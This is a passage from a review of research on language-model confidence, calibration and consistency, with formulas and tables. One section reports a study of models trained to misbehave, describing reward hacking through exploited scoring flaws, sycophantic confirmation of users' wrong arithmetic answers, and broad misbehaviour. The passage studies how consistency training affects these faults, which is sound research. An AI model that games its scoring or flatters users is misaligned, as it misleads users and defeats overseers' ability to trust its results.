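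They measure a violation by the profit that a trader could make for certain by betting against the forecasts. Moving the price of an event from $p_0$ to $p$ earns $\ln p-\ln p_0$ if the event happens and $\ln(1-p)-\ln(1-p_0)$ if it doesn't. For a claim with probability $p$ and a denial with probability $q$, the best guaranteed profit is

$$-2\ln\Bigl(\sqrt{p(1-q)}+\sqrt{(1-p)\,q}\Bigr)$$

For 0.7 and 0.5, the profit is 0.043, well above the 0.01 at which Paleka and colleagues count a check as failed. The measure is stricter near 0 and 1. For example, 0.5 and 0.6 add up to 1.1, and 0.89 and 0.01 add up to 0.9. Both sums are off by 0.1, but the profit is 0.010 for the first pair and 0.057 for the second.

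More consistent forecasters also had better Brier scores on questions whose outcomes were known. The correlation was above 0.9 for some rules about conditional probabilities but weak for other rules, possibly because many of the rules are easy to satisfy without knowing anything. A forecaster that answers 0.5 to every question passes seven of the ten rules, including the rule that the probabilities of a statement and its negation sum to 1, but fails both rules that involve multiplying conditional probabilities.

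The correlation suggests that making a forecaster more consistent might make it more accurate, and Paleka and colleagues tested this. Their program, ArbitrageForecaster, generates related questions, gets the model's forecast for each and moves the forecasts to the prices the trader would choose. For forecasts of 0.7 and 0.5, the new probability of the claim is 0.604, close to the 0.6 that averaging gives. The program improved consistency on the rules it used, but not on other rules, and forecasts became no more accurate. The lack of improvement in accuracy is compatible with the geometric guarantee, which covers only the total over all the wordings and guarantees little when contradictions are small. If the sum of a pair differs from 1 by 0.1, the gain is only 0.0025 per answer. The correlation may exist because stronger models are both more consistent and more accurate.

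*Dutch Books for Language Models* (Andrews and Sarkar, 2026) tests whether a model's forecasts about stock returns are consistent by measuring the guaranteed profit someone could make by betting against them. Contradictions increased when the events had richer logical relationships, and irrelevant details in the prompt could make them ten times as large.

### Whether "true" and "false" add up to one

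Imel and Qi tested three small open models, Qwen3-4B, Llama-3.2-3B and Gemma-3-4B, in simulations of how opinions spread. Each simulated person sees a claim, their own previous probability and their neighbours' probabilities, then reports a new probability. To create the matching question, Imel and Qi replaced the claim with its opposite and every probability $p$ with $1-p$. The two reports should add up to 1.

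On 2,304 questions taken from a running simulation, Qwen's pairs of reports added up to 1.18 on average, instead of 1. When the prompt also included the original evidence, the average fell to 0.89. On 48 real fact-checking claims, the average sum was 1.35 for claims that fact-checkers had supported and 1.02 for those they had refuted. The average for refuted claims is close to 1 only because errors in opposite directions cancel. The sum for a typical pair on a refuted claim differed from 1 by 0.29.

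Some of those claims were hard to negate exactly, so Imel and Qi also built 24 small worlds with only two possible outcomes, such as "the token is red" and "the token is blue". All three models still failed. The gap was two to ten times as large as the change from a paraphrase, so a model can look stable under rewording and still contradict itself. The failures were unevenly spread, and with the evidence in the prompt, 215 of Qwen's 288 pairs added up to exactly 1.

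Averaging repeated runs barely helped, because most of the error was the same in every run. For Llama, the gap was 0.184 between single replies and 0.168 between averages of 80 replies. Reminding the models that the two outcomes were opposites made Gemma more consistent. The reminder made no difference to Llama's consistency when the evidence was visible, and it increased Qwen's gap by about 0.1 when the evidence was not visible.

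The researchers then used the repaired probabilities to start the next round. After five rounds, the repair had lowered the Brier score averaged over the two wordings for all three models, but it beat the better of the two original wordings for only one model. Llama's unrepaired score was 0.071 with one wording and 0.345 with the other, so mixing them hurts a developer who happened to choose the better wording, though developers can't use consistency to tell which wording is better.

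### Nested labels

Decision models return probabilities that add up to 1 for each question, but this doesn't make answers to different questions agree. In *Do System One Decisions Add Up?* (September 2026), Joy tested Jev 1.13 and Laya, an open decision model with about 421 million parameters, on labels that belong to broader categories. "Pay bill", for example, belongs to "banking". Each model answered three kinds of question about 2,500 texts:

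1. Which broad category does the text belong to?
2. Which specific label does it have, out of all of them?
3. Which specific label does it have, assuming it belongs to a given category?

The probability of "banking" should equal the total probability of all the banking labels. The probability of "pay bill" should equal the probability of "banking" times the probability of "pay bill" given "banking". The gap in the table is half the sum of the absolute differences between the two sets of category probabilities, so 0 means exact agreement and 1 means no overlap. "Through categories" means a program multiplied the answers to the first and third questions and chose the most likely label.

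| Texts | Model | Gap | Accuracy, direct | Accuracy, through categories | ECE, direct | ECE, through categories |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TREC (types of question) | Jev | 0.22 | 72.2% | 60.4% | 0.058 | 0.079 |
| TREC | Laya | 0.42 | 28.8% | 34.4% | 0.203 | 0.169 |
| CLINC150 (customer requests) | Jev | 0.35 | 91.0% | 68.1% | 0.020 | 0.048 |
| CLINC150 | Laya | 0.59 | 23.1% | 44.4% | 0.160 | 0.080 |
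| MASSIVE (voice commands) | Jev | 0.26 | 83.3% | 66.9% | 0.036 | 0.061 |
| MASSIVE | Laya | 0.69 | 23.8% | 33.0% | 0.046 | 0.124 |

Going through the categories made Jev less accurate on every dataset and Laya more accurate. On MASSIVE, Laya gained 9.2 points of accuracy while its ECE nearly tripled, so accuracy can improve while calibration gets worse.

Jev failed, for example, on a request for help with an electricity bill. When asked directly, it gave "pay bill" a probability of 1. When asked for the category, it gave "utility" the highest probability and "banking", which contains "pay bill", zero. This reduced "pay bill" to zero as well, and the program chose "calculator". Some of the disagreement comes from ambiguous category names, since "utility" in this dataset covers tools such as calculators but can also mean an electricity company. Laya's software also applies a different temperature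 depending on the number of options, which may account for some of its gaps.

Averaging the two sets of label probabilities would be a poor repair for Jev. On CLINC150, its Brier score, summed over all labels, was 0.136 when it answered directly and 0.440 when it went through the categories. The averaged probabilities would score at most 0.288, but that is still about twice the direct score. A developer needs labelled examples to find out which method is more accurate.

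### Several answers in one response

RLCR's confidences in rival answers, which come from separate runs, can add up to more than 1. *Reaching Beyond the Mode* trains Qwen3-8B to write $K$ different answers in one response, each with its own confidence $q_i$. With $y_i=1$ for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, the reward is

$$R=\sum_{i=1}^{K}y_i-\frac1K\sum_{i=1}^{K}(q_i-y_i)^2$$

For a single answer, this reward is the same as RLCR's. With three answers, the Brier penalty on each has a weight of only 1/3, so the model can't increase its reward by making deliberate errors. When only one answer can be right, a further reward for correct format requires the confidences to add up to at most 1.

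The table compares three separate responses from a model trained with ordinary RLCR to one response that contains three answers. The medical cases can have several acceptable diagnoses. The HotpotQA questions lack one or both of the relevant paragraphs.

| Questions | Training | Right answers per three | Tokens for three | Accuracy of top answer | ECE of top answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medical cases | one answer | 0.65 | 1,378 | 55% | 0.02 |
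| Medical cases | three answers | 0.77 | 510 | 43% | 0.01 |
| Altered HotpotQA | one answer | 0.22 | 1,782 | 17% | 0.13 |
| Altered HotpotQA | three answers | 0.27 | 622 | 19% | 0.31 |
| Programming | one answer | 0.89 | 518 | 27% | 0.53 |
| Programming | three answers | 1.38 | 251 | 48% | 0.37 |

The model trained with the new method produced more right answers with far fewer tokens than separate runs, which repeat much of the same reasoning. On the medical cases, however, its top answer was right less often than the ordinary model's, so the ordinary model would be better for someone who wants a single diagnosis.

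On HotpotQA, calibration got worse because the model tended to make its three confidences add up to 1. This is consistent with the rules of probability, but it implies that one of the three answers must be right. The right answer was among the three only 27% of the time, so a calibrated model's confidences would have added up to about 0.27 on average. Reinforcement learning could in principle have corrected this, but the model didn't produce low enough totals during training. In a sample response to a medical case, the confidences also add up to 1 (0.40 for tuberculosis and 0.30 each for pneumonia and bronchitis), although more than one diagnosis can be acceptable.

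### When agreement strengthens a mistake

Consistency training usually uses the model's own outputs as targets, so it can reinforce whatever the model already does. Suppose a model names Sydney as Australia's capital in 70% of runs and Canberra in 30%. Training it on its most common answer could make it answer Sydney every time. The model would then be perfectly consistent, but its confidence in the wrong answer, measured by sampling, would have risen from 0.7 to 1.

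In *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment*, Africa and Mani (2026) tested seven consistency methods on 108 open models that they had trained to misbehave. Some methods train the model on its most probable reply or on its own revision of a draft. Others train the model to respond to a prompt containing a misleading hint as it would without the hint.

The effect depended on the fault. With the two best methods, models exploited flaws in task scoring less often in 80% of runs. Broad misbehaviour learned from a narrow set of bad examples, such as risky financial advice, fell in about 75% of runs with the two best methods for that fault. Sycophancy weakened in only 12% to 42% of runs, depending on the method. The models had learned to confirm users' answers to arithmetic problems, and the test measured whether they also confirmed wrong ones.

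Africa and Mani prove that choosing the highest-scoring of several replies makes a fault more common if replies with higher scores are more likely to show it. Suppose 60% of a model's replies are sycophantic and these always score higher than the rest. The highest-scoring of three replies is then sycophantic with probability $1-0.4^3$, or 94%. If sycophantic replies always score lower, the probability is $0.6^3$, or 22%. A developer can therefore check a sample of scored replies for this pattern before training.

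That check misses some problems. Much of the improvement in the less stable faults came from training on the model's own replies without any selection, while selection and revision contributed to the rise in sycophancy. The experiments measured misbehaviour in models built to misbehave, so they don't show how often consistency training damages calibration in ordinary models.

Asking for several estimates can also backfire when no training is involved. Jhang (2026), in *Multi-Estimate Elicitation Does Not Uniformly Debias Language Model Judgments*, asked models for five estimates of a probability, each with a weight, and averaged them. The first stage compared this with asking for one number in six set-ups, including Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Gemini 3.8 Flash. Of 45 planned tests, 11 confirmed the predicted effect, but only one of those effects exceeded the minimum size Jhang had set in advance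 as worth attention. That effect was harmful, because when gpt-oss-120b was told that an event had happened, it gave the event a probability further below 100% if asked for several estimates than if asked for one.

A later experiment measured the effect of asking for weights separately from the effect of using them. Some of its problems had an exact answer. For example, if 10% of people have a disease, and a test detects 90% of cases but also flags 10% of healthy people, a positive result means a 50% chance of disease. Asking for weights raised the average error on such problems by 2.75 percentage points. It also made the models less consistent, widening the gap between their answers to positive and negative descriptions of the same facts by 3.88 points. Using the weights instead of a plain average changed the error and the gap by less than 0.07 points each, so the harm came from the request.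 When the prompt asked for a short calculation instead, the error was close to the lowest possible.

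## Testing confidence under new wording, ambiguity and new tasks

Most studies of confidence use one prompt wording, questions with one accepted answer, and an automatic grader. A method's good score may depend on any of these choices, so several studies have compared methods while changing the prompt, the kind of question or the model.

### Rewording the instructions

Xia, Ulmer and colleagues (2026), in *Calibration Is Not Enough*, tested ten ways to estimate confidence on 11 models, including GPT-4o and open models with 7 to 123 billion parameters. They used 1,000 questions from each of four sets: Natural Questions, TriviaQA, PopQA and SciQ, a set of science questions. They kept every question fixed and worded the instruction to answer it in ten ways, such as "answer the question" and "provide an answer to the question". With $c_i^{(m)}$ for the confidence in the answer to question $i$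 under prompt $m$, their measure is

$$\text{robustness}=1-\frac1N\sum_{i=1}^{N}\text{Std}_m\bigl(c_i^{(m)}\bigr)$$

If half the prompts lead to a confidence of 0.9 and half to 0.7, the standard deviation is 0.1 and robustness is 0.9. The lowest possible score is 0.5, when half the confidences are 0 and half are 1, so 0.9 is less impressive than it would be on a scale that started at 0.

Stated confidence had a robustness of 0.986 on this test. Xia and colleagues then reworded the request for confidence in seven ways. In three prompts, they asked for a probability on different scales (0 to 1, 0 to 100%, and 0 to 10). In two, they asked for "confidence" or "certainty" instead. In the last two, they offered 13 phrases, from "almost no chance" to "almost certain", as a plain or a lettered list. Robustness fell to 0.913, which means the average standard deviation rose about sixfold, from 0.014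 to 0.087.

Some of this increase comes from converting phrases to numbers. A fixed table turns "highly likely" into 0.9, even if the model would have written 0.95 when asked for a number. Confidences agreed better across scales and synonyms than between numbers and phrases. Models with up to 32 billion parameters were less consistent than larger ones.

Even the 0.986 is favourable, because the measure counts only prompts that led to the same answer as the default prompt. On PopQA, this excluded 36% of the prompts. Xia and colleagues also never reworded the question itself, so the results don't show what happens when two users word the same question differently.

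High average robustness can hide large jumps in confidence, too. A 14-billion-parameter Qwen model correctly named the anode as the electrode where oxidation occurs under all ten prompts. When it checked its own answer, it gave "True" a probability of 1.00 under five prompts and 0.00 under the other five. This self-checking method still had an average robustness of 0.95 on SciQ.

### Confidence that ignores the answer

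An estimator that gives every answer nearly the same confidence is also very robust. To detect such estimators, Xia and colleagues drew ten answers to each question, grouped them by meaning, and compared the largest group with the smallest. Sensitivity is the average confidence gap between answers in different groups minus the average gap between answers within the largest group. The table shows results on PopQA, averaged over the models.

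| Source of confidence | ECE | AUROC | Robustness | Sensitivity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Token probability of the answer | 0.39 | 0.84 | 0.95 | 0.20 |
| The same after Platt scaling | 0.28 | 0.84 | 0.99 | 0.04 |
| Probability of "True" when the model checks its answer | 0.33 | 0.80 | 0.93 | 0.25 |
| Probe on the last token of the answer | 0.14 | 0.88 | 0.92 | 0.10 |
| Probe on the last token of the question | 0.08 | 0.82 | 0.97 | 0.00 |
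| Stated confidence | 0.61 | 0.66 | 0.98 | 0.07 |

Platt scaling narrowed the range of confidences, which raised robustness and lowered sensitivity without changing AUROC. Robustness and sensitivity therefore depend partly on how widely an estimator's confidences vary.

The probe on the question had the lowest ECE in the table and a good AUROC, although it has no access to the answer. A simple case shows how this can happen. Suppose each question has its own chance $p$ of a right answer, these chances are spread evenly between 0 and 1, and the estimator reports $p$ exactly. It is then perfectly calibrated. The confidences of wrong answers have density $2(1-p)$, and a random right answer has a confidence above $p$ with probability $1-p^2$, so

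$$\text{AUROC}=\int_0^1 2(1-p)(1-p^2)\,dp=\frac56\approx0.83$$

Yet this estimator gives every answer to the same question the same confidence, so it is useful for deciding which questions to pass to a person but not for choosing between two candidate answers. Tests that score only one answer per question can't reveal this limitation.

The probe on the answer can also give very different confidences to replies that mean the same thing. When a 70-billion-parameter Llama model answered a question about lenses, the probe gave "Concave lens" a confidence of 0.07 and "Concave" a confidence of 1.00. The two replies end in different tokens, and the probe uses only the hidden state at the last token.

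High sensitivity doesn't prove good judgement either. In a simulation by Xia and colleagues, an estimator that reported 0 or 1 at random had a sensitivity of 0.18. Comparing sensitivity across different kinds of answer pairs gives better evidence. When confidence was measured as the probability of "True", sensitivity was 0.35 for pairs with one right and one wrong answer, and 0.23 for pairs in which both answers were right or both were wrong. For stated confidence, the figures were almost equal, at 0.09 and 0.08.

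### An audit of two recent models

In *An Analysis of Training-Free Self-Reported Confidence in Language Models*, Meyer, Rossi and colleagues (2026) tested DeepSeek Flash and Claude Sonnet 5 on 100 TriviaQA questions. Each model stated its confidence with its answer, and in a second call estimated how likely that answer was to be true. It then answered the question three more times, and the share of matching answers served as another confidence estimate.

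| Source of confidence | ECE, DeepSeek | AUROC, DeepSeek | ECE, Sonnet | AUROC, Sonnet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stated with the answer | 0.029 | 0.956 | 0.048 | 0.937 |
| Stated in a second call | 0.133 | 0.920 | 0.075 | 0.959 |
| Agreement of three more answers | 0.064 | 0.765 | 0.144 | 0.790 |

Both models stated useful confidences on these quiz questions without any calibration training, but the numbers depended on the prompt's wording. Meyer and colleagues kept each answer fixed and repeated the second call with two other wordings. In one, they asked for the probability that the answer was correct, from 0 to 100. In the other, they asked for the probability that it was incorrect and subtracted that from 1.

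On average, confidence changed by 0.043 to 0.084, depending on the model and wording. Four to nine of the 99 answers the researchers kept (4.0% to 9.1%) crossed a threshold of 0.8. If a program showed answers above 0.8 and sent the rest to a person, the wording alone would determine what happened to those four to nine answers. Some of Sonnet's changes may be ordinary variation between runs, because its interface didn't allow a temperature of zero.

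Neither new wording improved AUROC for both models. The paraphrase raised DeepSeek's from 0.920 to 0.944, but both new wordings lowered Sonnet's, from 0.959 to 0.927 and 0.909.

Agreement among further answers was the weakest signal, partly because models repeated their mistakes. All three further answers matched the original answer for four of DeepSeek's nine errors and two of Sonnet's eight. Averaging this agreement with the models' stated confidence did not reliably improve results.

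These error counts are very small. A 95% confidence interval for four out of nine is about 14% to 79%, so the audit shows that unanimous errors occur but not how common they are. With nine errors, changing how one ranks against the right answers can also move AUROC by up to 0.11.

*Position: Uncertainty Quantification in LLMs is Just Unsupervised Clustering* argues that most current methods share this weakness of repeated sampling. That criticism applies much more to sampling than to probes or rewards that learn from graded answers. *Uncovering Confident Failures* defines TU, a measure that compares models of similar size. TU adds the variation among a model's own replies to the gap between how similar replies are within a model and across models.

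### Grading errors and long answers

A grader that marks right answers as wrong makes a well-calibrated model look overconfident. For example, TriviaQA's answer key lists ten Grand Slam singles titles for the tennis player Jimmy Connors, so a grading program marked the correct answer, eight, as wrong. The program also failed to match some names written in a different form.

Meyer and colleagues checked every answer that the program had marked wrong. Four of DeepSeek's 14 apparent errors were right answers, and one concerned a disputed question, the origin of French fries. Three of Sonnet's 12 were right, and one concerned the same question. These corrections raised accuracy from 86% to 90.9% for DeepSeek and from 88% to 91.9% for Sonnet. The researchers didn't describe a similar check of the answers marked right, so the corrected figures may be slightly too high.

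Such errors can hide good discrimination. DeepSeek's stated confidence had an AUROC of 0.956 with nine real errors. Suppose the four wrongly marked answers had the same spread of confidence as its other right answers. Each of them would then rank below a random right answer only half the time, and the measured AUROC would be

$$\frac{9\times0.956+4\times0.5}{13}\approx0.82$$

The problem grows as models improve. If a model has accuracy $a$ and a grader misjudges a share $e$ of both right and wrong answers, the share of apparent errors that are really right answers is

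$$\frac{ae}{ae+(1-a)(1-e)}$$

If a grader mislabels 5% of right answers and 5% of wrong ones ($e=0.05$), then 32% of the answers it marks wrong are actually right for a model that is right 90% of the time, and 72% for a model that is right 98% of the time. An error rate of 5% is realistic. Xia and colleagues compared their grader, GPT-4o, with two people on 200 answers. The two people agreed on 93% of the answers, and GPT-4o matched them on about 95% of those.

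For long answers, evaluators must also decide whether to score confidence in each claim or in the whole reply. If a reply contains five independent claims, each with a 95% chance of being right, the chance that all five are right is about 77%. A single confidence of 95% could therefore be accurate for a typical claim but much too high for the whole reply.

One solution is to ask the model for its confidence in each claim. Meyer and colleagues had DeepSeek write five claims about each of 20 people, with a confidence for each, and had Sonnet check the claims against Wikipedia. Sonnet marked 20 of the 100 claims as contradicted, but a manual check overturned 15 of these verdicts. After that check, Wikipedia supported 83 claims, contradicted five and didn't settle 12.

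The result depends on how those 12 claims are counted. Among the other 88, accuracy was 94% and average confidence was about 91%, so DeepSeek looked slightly underconfident. If all 12 were false and had similar confidences, accuracy would be 83% and DeepSeek would be overconfident by 8 points. Confidence averaged 92% for the supported claims and 83% for the contradicted ones, but this small gap is based on only five contradicted claims.

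### Questions with several right answers

A spread of answers can mean that a model doesn't know, as with the birth year of an obscure painter, or that many answers are right, as with prime numbers below 20. Tomov, Fuchsgruber and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Certainty*, prove that the spread alone can't separate these cases. They compare the model's probabilities over meanings, $p$, with a true distribution, $p^*$, which gives each right answer its share:

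$$\underbrace{-\sum_k p^*_k\ln p_k}_{\text{total uncertainty}}=\underbrace{H(p^*)}_{\text{ambiguity}}+\underbrace{\text{KL}(p^*\,\|\,p)}_{\text{missing knowledge}}$$

If there is only one right answer, the ambiguity is zero and the last term is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gives that answer. A model that spreads its replies evenly over eight possible years gives the right one a probability of at most 1/8, so the term is at least $\ln 8$, or 2.08 nats. High entropy therefore guarantees that the model lacks knowledge. If the model is rarely both sure and wrong, low entropy usually means that it knows the answer.

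The guarantee disappears when a question can have several right answers. For any distribution $p$ the model gives over $K$ answers, the true distribution might be exactly $p$, in which case the model is missing no knowledge. Or the only right answer might be the one the model considers least likely. The model gives that answer a probability of at most $1/K$, so the missing knowledge is at least $\ln K$. Any formula that uses only $p$ gives the same result in both cases.

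Comparing several models doesn't solve the problem. If eight models each always name a different prime, they disagree as much as possible, but averaging their predictions gives an exactly even spread over the eight primes.

To test this, Tomov and colleagues estimated $p^*$ for each question from how often Wikipedia mentions each right answer together with the subject. For a question asking for a princess in the film *Frozen*, they counted 188 mentions of Elsa and 91 of Anna, which gives shares of 0.67 and 0.33. They did this for 468 questions with several answers from MAQA and 2,553 ambiguous questions from AmbigQA. The table shows how often, given two questions, each measure ranked the one with more missing knowledge higher, where 0.5 is chance. The scores are averaged over base and instruction-tuned versions of three models with 8 to 14 billion parameters.

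| Measure | TriviaQA (one answer) | MAQA | AmbigQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Semantic entropy | 0.82 | 0.55 | 0.61 |
| Probability of the reply | 0.75 | 0.53 | 0.60 |
| Disagreement among three models | 0.86 | 0.51 | 0.59 |
| Linear probe on the question | 0.69 | 0.60 | 0.57 |
| Small network on the question | 0.74 | 0.59 | 0.62 |

Disagreement among models was the best measure on TriviaQA but was no better than chance on MAQA. Several measures ranked the most ambiguous questions in the wrong order, because a model that always gives the same answer to such a question is far from the true distribution. *MAQA* (2024) had also found that AmbigQA's questions affect uncertainty measures less than MAQA's do, because most AmbigQA questions call for a single answer despite their ambiguity.

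This is a demanding definition of knowledge. A model that always names Elsa is always right, but it scores badly because it never names Anna. Most users want a right answer and don't need a model to match Wikipedia's proportions. Part of the drop to near chance may therefore reflect the choice of target.

Goloburda, Vashurin and colleagues (2026), in *Why Don't You Know?*, used a more practical test that counts any valid answer as correct. They wrote 539 sets of three related questions. In each set, one question has a single answer, one asks for any of several valid answers ("Name one of the two main factions in the English Civil War"), and one leaves out information needed to answer it. For the last kind, only a request for clarification counts as correct.

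Their score measures how much accuracy improves when a program discards up to 75% of the answers, starting with the most uncertain. It is 1 for a perfect ranking and 0 for random discarding. The table averages the scores of five models, including GPT-4.1 and Llama 3.3 70B, for four of the 16 methods.

| Method | One answer | Several answers | One answer, mixed with unclear questions | All three kinds |
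|---|---|---|---|---|
| Semantic density | 0.64 | 0.39 | 0.43 | 0.38 |
| Stated confidence | 0.61 | 0.26 | 0.42 | 0.32 |
| Semantic entropy | 0.59 | 0.43 | 0.44 | 0.43 |
| Probability of the reply | 0.58 | 0.42 | 0.44 | 0.42 |

Semantic density, which combines token probabilities with similarity in meaning, was the best of 16 methods on questions with a single answer, but not on questions that had several answers or lacked information. All 16 methods did worse on those questions, though still clearly better than chance.

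The two changes had opposite effects on uncertainty. It rose when a question had several valid answers, as in the example of the primes. When a question lacked information, the models almost never asked for it. They picked one interpretation and answered confidently, so their uncertainty was lower than on questions they got wrong. A cut-off that accepts more valid answers to open questions would therefore also accept more answers to questions that lack information.

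When questions had several right answers, the performance of stated confidence dropped the most on average. It stayed competitive for GPT-4.1 but fell sharply for Llama 3.3 70B. In principle, stated confidence should handle these questions best, because it refers to one answer and needn't shrink as the number of alternatives grows. None of the five models tested was a reasoning model, so newer models might do better.

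### Eighty models on one benchmark

*Revisiting Uncertainty Estimation and Calibration of Large Language Models* (Tao, Dong and colleagues, 2025) is the broadest comparison, covering 80 models with up to 671 billion parameters. It tested them on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU, with three measures of confidence: the average token probability of the whole response, a number stated by the model, and the doubt expressed by hedges such as "probably". Another language model read each response and converted its hedges into a number. Newer models have since replaced most of those tested, so the ranking is out of date, but the comparison still shows that accuracy and calibration are only weakly related.

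GPT-4.1, Llama 3.1 405B and Llama 4 Maverick were among the most accurate models but had poor uncertainty estimates. The reasoning version of Qwen3-235B-A22B was right only 67% of the time, about 15 points below GPT-4.1, yet it was among the best on all three measures. ECE and AUROC were nearly unrelated across models, especially for hedges.

Post-training improved both ECE and AUROC in the Qwen3 family. Base models could still have well-calibrated answer probabilities, as the reliability diagrams for GPT-4 suggest, because the two studies measured different things. OpenAI used the probability of a single answer letter, while Tao and colleagues had the models reason briefly first and averaged the token probabilities over the whole response, where most tokens concern wording and reasoning rather than the final choice. Base models also tend to be worse at following a request to state a confidence,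 so their stated confidence may not reflect their answer probabilities.

Average AUROC was also more than 10% higher in mathematics, physics, biology and health than in law, philosophy, history and psychology. A developer who tests confidence on mathematics problems may therefore overestimate how well it works on legal questions. RLCR's calibration similarly depended on the task.

Averaged over all models, hedges gave the best ECE and AUROC, roughly 10% better than the next best measure. Some of this advantage may come from how the test handled poor responses. Small models often didn't follow the instructions or expressed no doubt, and the judging model tended to rate such responses as very uncertain. Many of these responses were also wrong, so AUROC rose without the model having detected its own errors. Tao and colleagues also excluded responses from which their program couldn't extract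 a score, which could make a model's results look better or worse depending on which responses were excluded.

They also tested the judging model only on a small scale. Petridis and colleagues found that how consistently a model uses such phrases is only loosely related to whether it uses them as people do, so a model can use them consistently and still mislead its readers.
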